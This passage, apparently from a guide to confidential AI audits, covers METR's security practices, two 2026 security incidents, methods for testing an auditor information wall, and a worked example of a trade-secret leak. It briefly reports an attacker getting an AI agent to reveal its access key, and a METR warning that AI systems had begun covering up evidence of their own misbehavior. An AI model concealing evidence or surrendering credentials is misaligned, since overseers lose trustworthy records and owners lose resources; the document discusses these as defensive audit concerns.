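The policy also lists easy ways to reveal confidential information by accident. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. Telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model can reveal, by elimination, which one it does have. Staff could also reveal something by betting on a public prediction market. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews each one.

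#### Two incidents in 2026

In March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data put an AI-written app online. A flaw in the app switched off its login check, so anyone on the internet could reach it for several days. An attacker found the app and asked the AI agent inside for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. The developer had given METR these credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use a lot of computing and produce odd errors.

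In May, attackers used AI agents to speed up their search for weaknesses in METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database was supposed to contain only outputs from non-sensitive models, but someone had also added some sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR had taken the entry point down after a tip about the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

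The barriers worked in March, since the stolen key gave access only to public models. The May incident is more worrying for an audit because the data were in the wrong place, and access rules can't protect a sensitive file stored as an ordinary one. METR has since moved its public applications to a separate system, hired a head of security and expanded its logging.

METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) gives an outside opinion on its controls. SOC 2 is a common security standard, and a Type 1 report assesses whether an organization's controls are well designed on a particular date. Testing whether they work over the following months requires a Type 2 report. A developer about to share its secrets should ask for a Type 2 report or run its own tests during the audit.

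### Four ways to test the wall

**Access logs** show who opened which file and when. The filter team can compare them with the withholding log every evening and, if an auditor's account has opened a withheld record, ask that auditor about it. METR's experience in March suggests agreeing beforehand on what counts as unusual. If auditors normally open 150 records a day, someone should ask why one of them opened 900. Nobody on the audit team should be able to edit the access logs. Nor should any AI agent that helps with the reading, since METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior.

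**Planted marker files** are invented records that the filter should catch. If the referee adds 100 of them, such as fake legal memos and medical chats, and the filter releases four, its miss rate for records like these is probably between about 1% and 10%. The rate for real records may be higher, because people tend to invent obvious examples. The referee needs to keep a list of the markers so that the auditors do not count them as evidence.

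Markers can also help trace a leak. If a document contains two trivial details, each with two versions, there are four combinations, one for each of the four auditors. If a copy later turns up at a rival company, its details show whose version it came from. Ten such details would distinguish 1,024 readers. This method won't catch someone who remembers the idea and explains it in their own words.

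**Interviews** can reveal what someone remembers or overheard. The referee should speak to each auditor alone and begin with open questions, such as "What do you know about how the developer chose its training data?" Asking whether they have heard that a third of the data came from patient forums would leak the secret to any auditor who hadn't heard it. An auditor who has misused a secret may lie, so interviews work best alongside the logs.

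**Sampling released files** means having a second reader check some of the files the filter let through, using the elusion rate to measure its errors. In a short audit, the reader should do this every few days, because a mistake that affects one auditor if found on Day 10 may affect the whole report if it isn't found until Day 28.

### One leak from discovery to closure

Suppose on Day 11 of the 30-day audit, the statistician opens an incident record with a spreadsheet attached. A hidden second tab lists the sources of the chatbot's medical training text and the share that came from each. The filter team's software had checked only the first tab. The statistician, who is not one of the two auditors allowed to read trade secrets, doesn't realize that the list is a trade secret and uses it to decide which incidents to examine first.

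On Day 16 the software engineer, who does have permission, opens the same record and recognizes the training recipe. The engineer closes the record and reports it to the privacy lawyer who leads the filter team. Within an hour, the lawyer blocks the record, informs the developer and the referee, and tells the auditors not to discuss it.

The access log shows that only the statistician and the engineer opened the file. But the referee learns from interviewing the pharmacist that the pharmacist also knows part of the secret, because the statistician mentioned over lunch that a third of the medical text came from patient forums.

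The filter team then looks for other files with the same problem. It has screened 3,600 records, and 140 of them include spreadsheets. Nine have a tab that the software skipped, and two of those tabs contain protected material, namely the recipe and a list of eleven users' e-mail addresses. Nobody has opened the list of addresses. The team blocks it, corrects the software and screens all 140 records again.

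The privacy lawyer tells the developer about the addresses the same day. Under the GDPR, a company must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The developer may decide that an unopened list poses no such risk, but it should record its reasons.

The model protocol requires the statistician to destroy any notes on the recipe, but doing so immediately would also destroy the evidence of how the statistician used the recipe. So the referee first takes one sealed copy, much as the Virginia court could keep a copy of Richman's files, and the statistician then deletes the rest. The copy shows that the recipe affected which incidents the statistician examined, and therefore affected an estimate that the developer had left about 40 known cases out of its reports.

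The lead auditor sets that estimate aside and names a new statistician, who can start on Day 22, after the three working days' notice that the protocol requires. The new statistician gets the question and the released records but does not see the first estimate. By Day 24, the new statistician has estimated 37 cases, with a likely range of 30 to 45, and the report uses that figure. If the new estimate had been 15, the lead auditor would have had to explain the difference before publishing any number.

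The first statistician had planned to join another AI developer in January. Banning the move for a year would be harsh on someone who never agreed to read trade secrets, and the ban might not hold up in California. Instead, the statistician signs a promise to keep the recipe secret, and the new employer agrees to keep them off medical training data for twelve months. The pharmacist signs the same promise and stays on the audit. The filter team's firm pays for the replacement because its software missed the tab.

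On Day 29 the referee confirms that the filter team has blocked both files and finished its second search, that the statistician has deleted the notes, and that everyone has signed. The referee then closes the incident, and the audit report includes this statement:

> A filtering error let one auditor read a trade secret without permission, and a second auditor heard part of it. We replaced the first auditor and repeated the affected estimate without the leaked record. The estimate changed from about 40 cases to 37. The referee holds a sealed account of the error.
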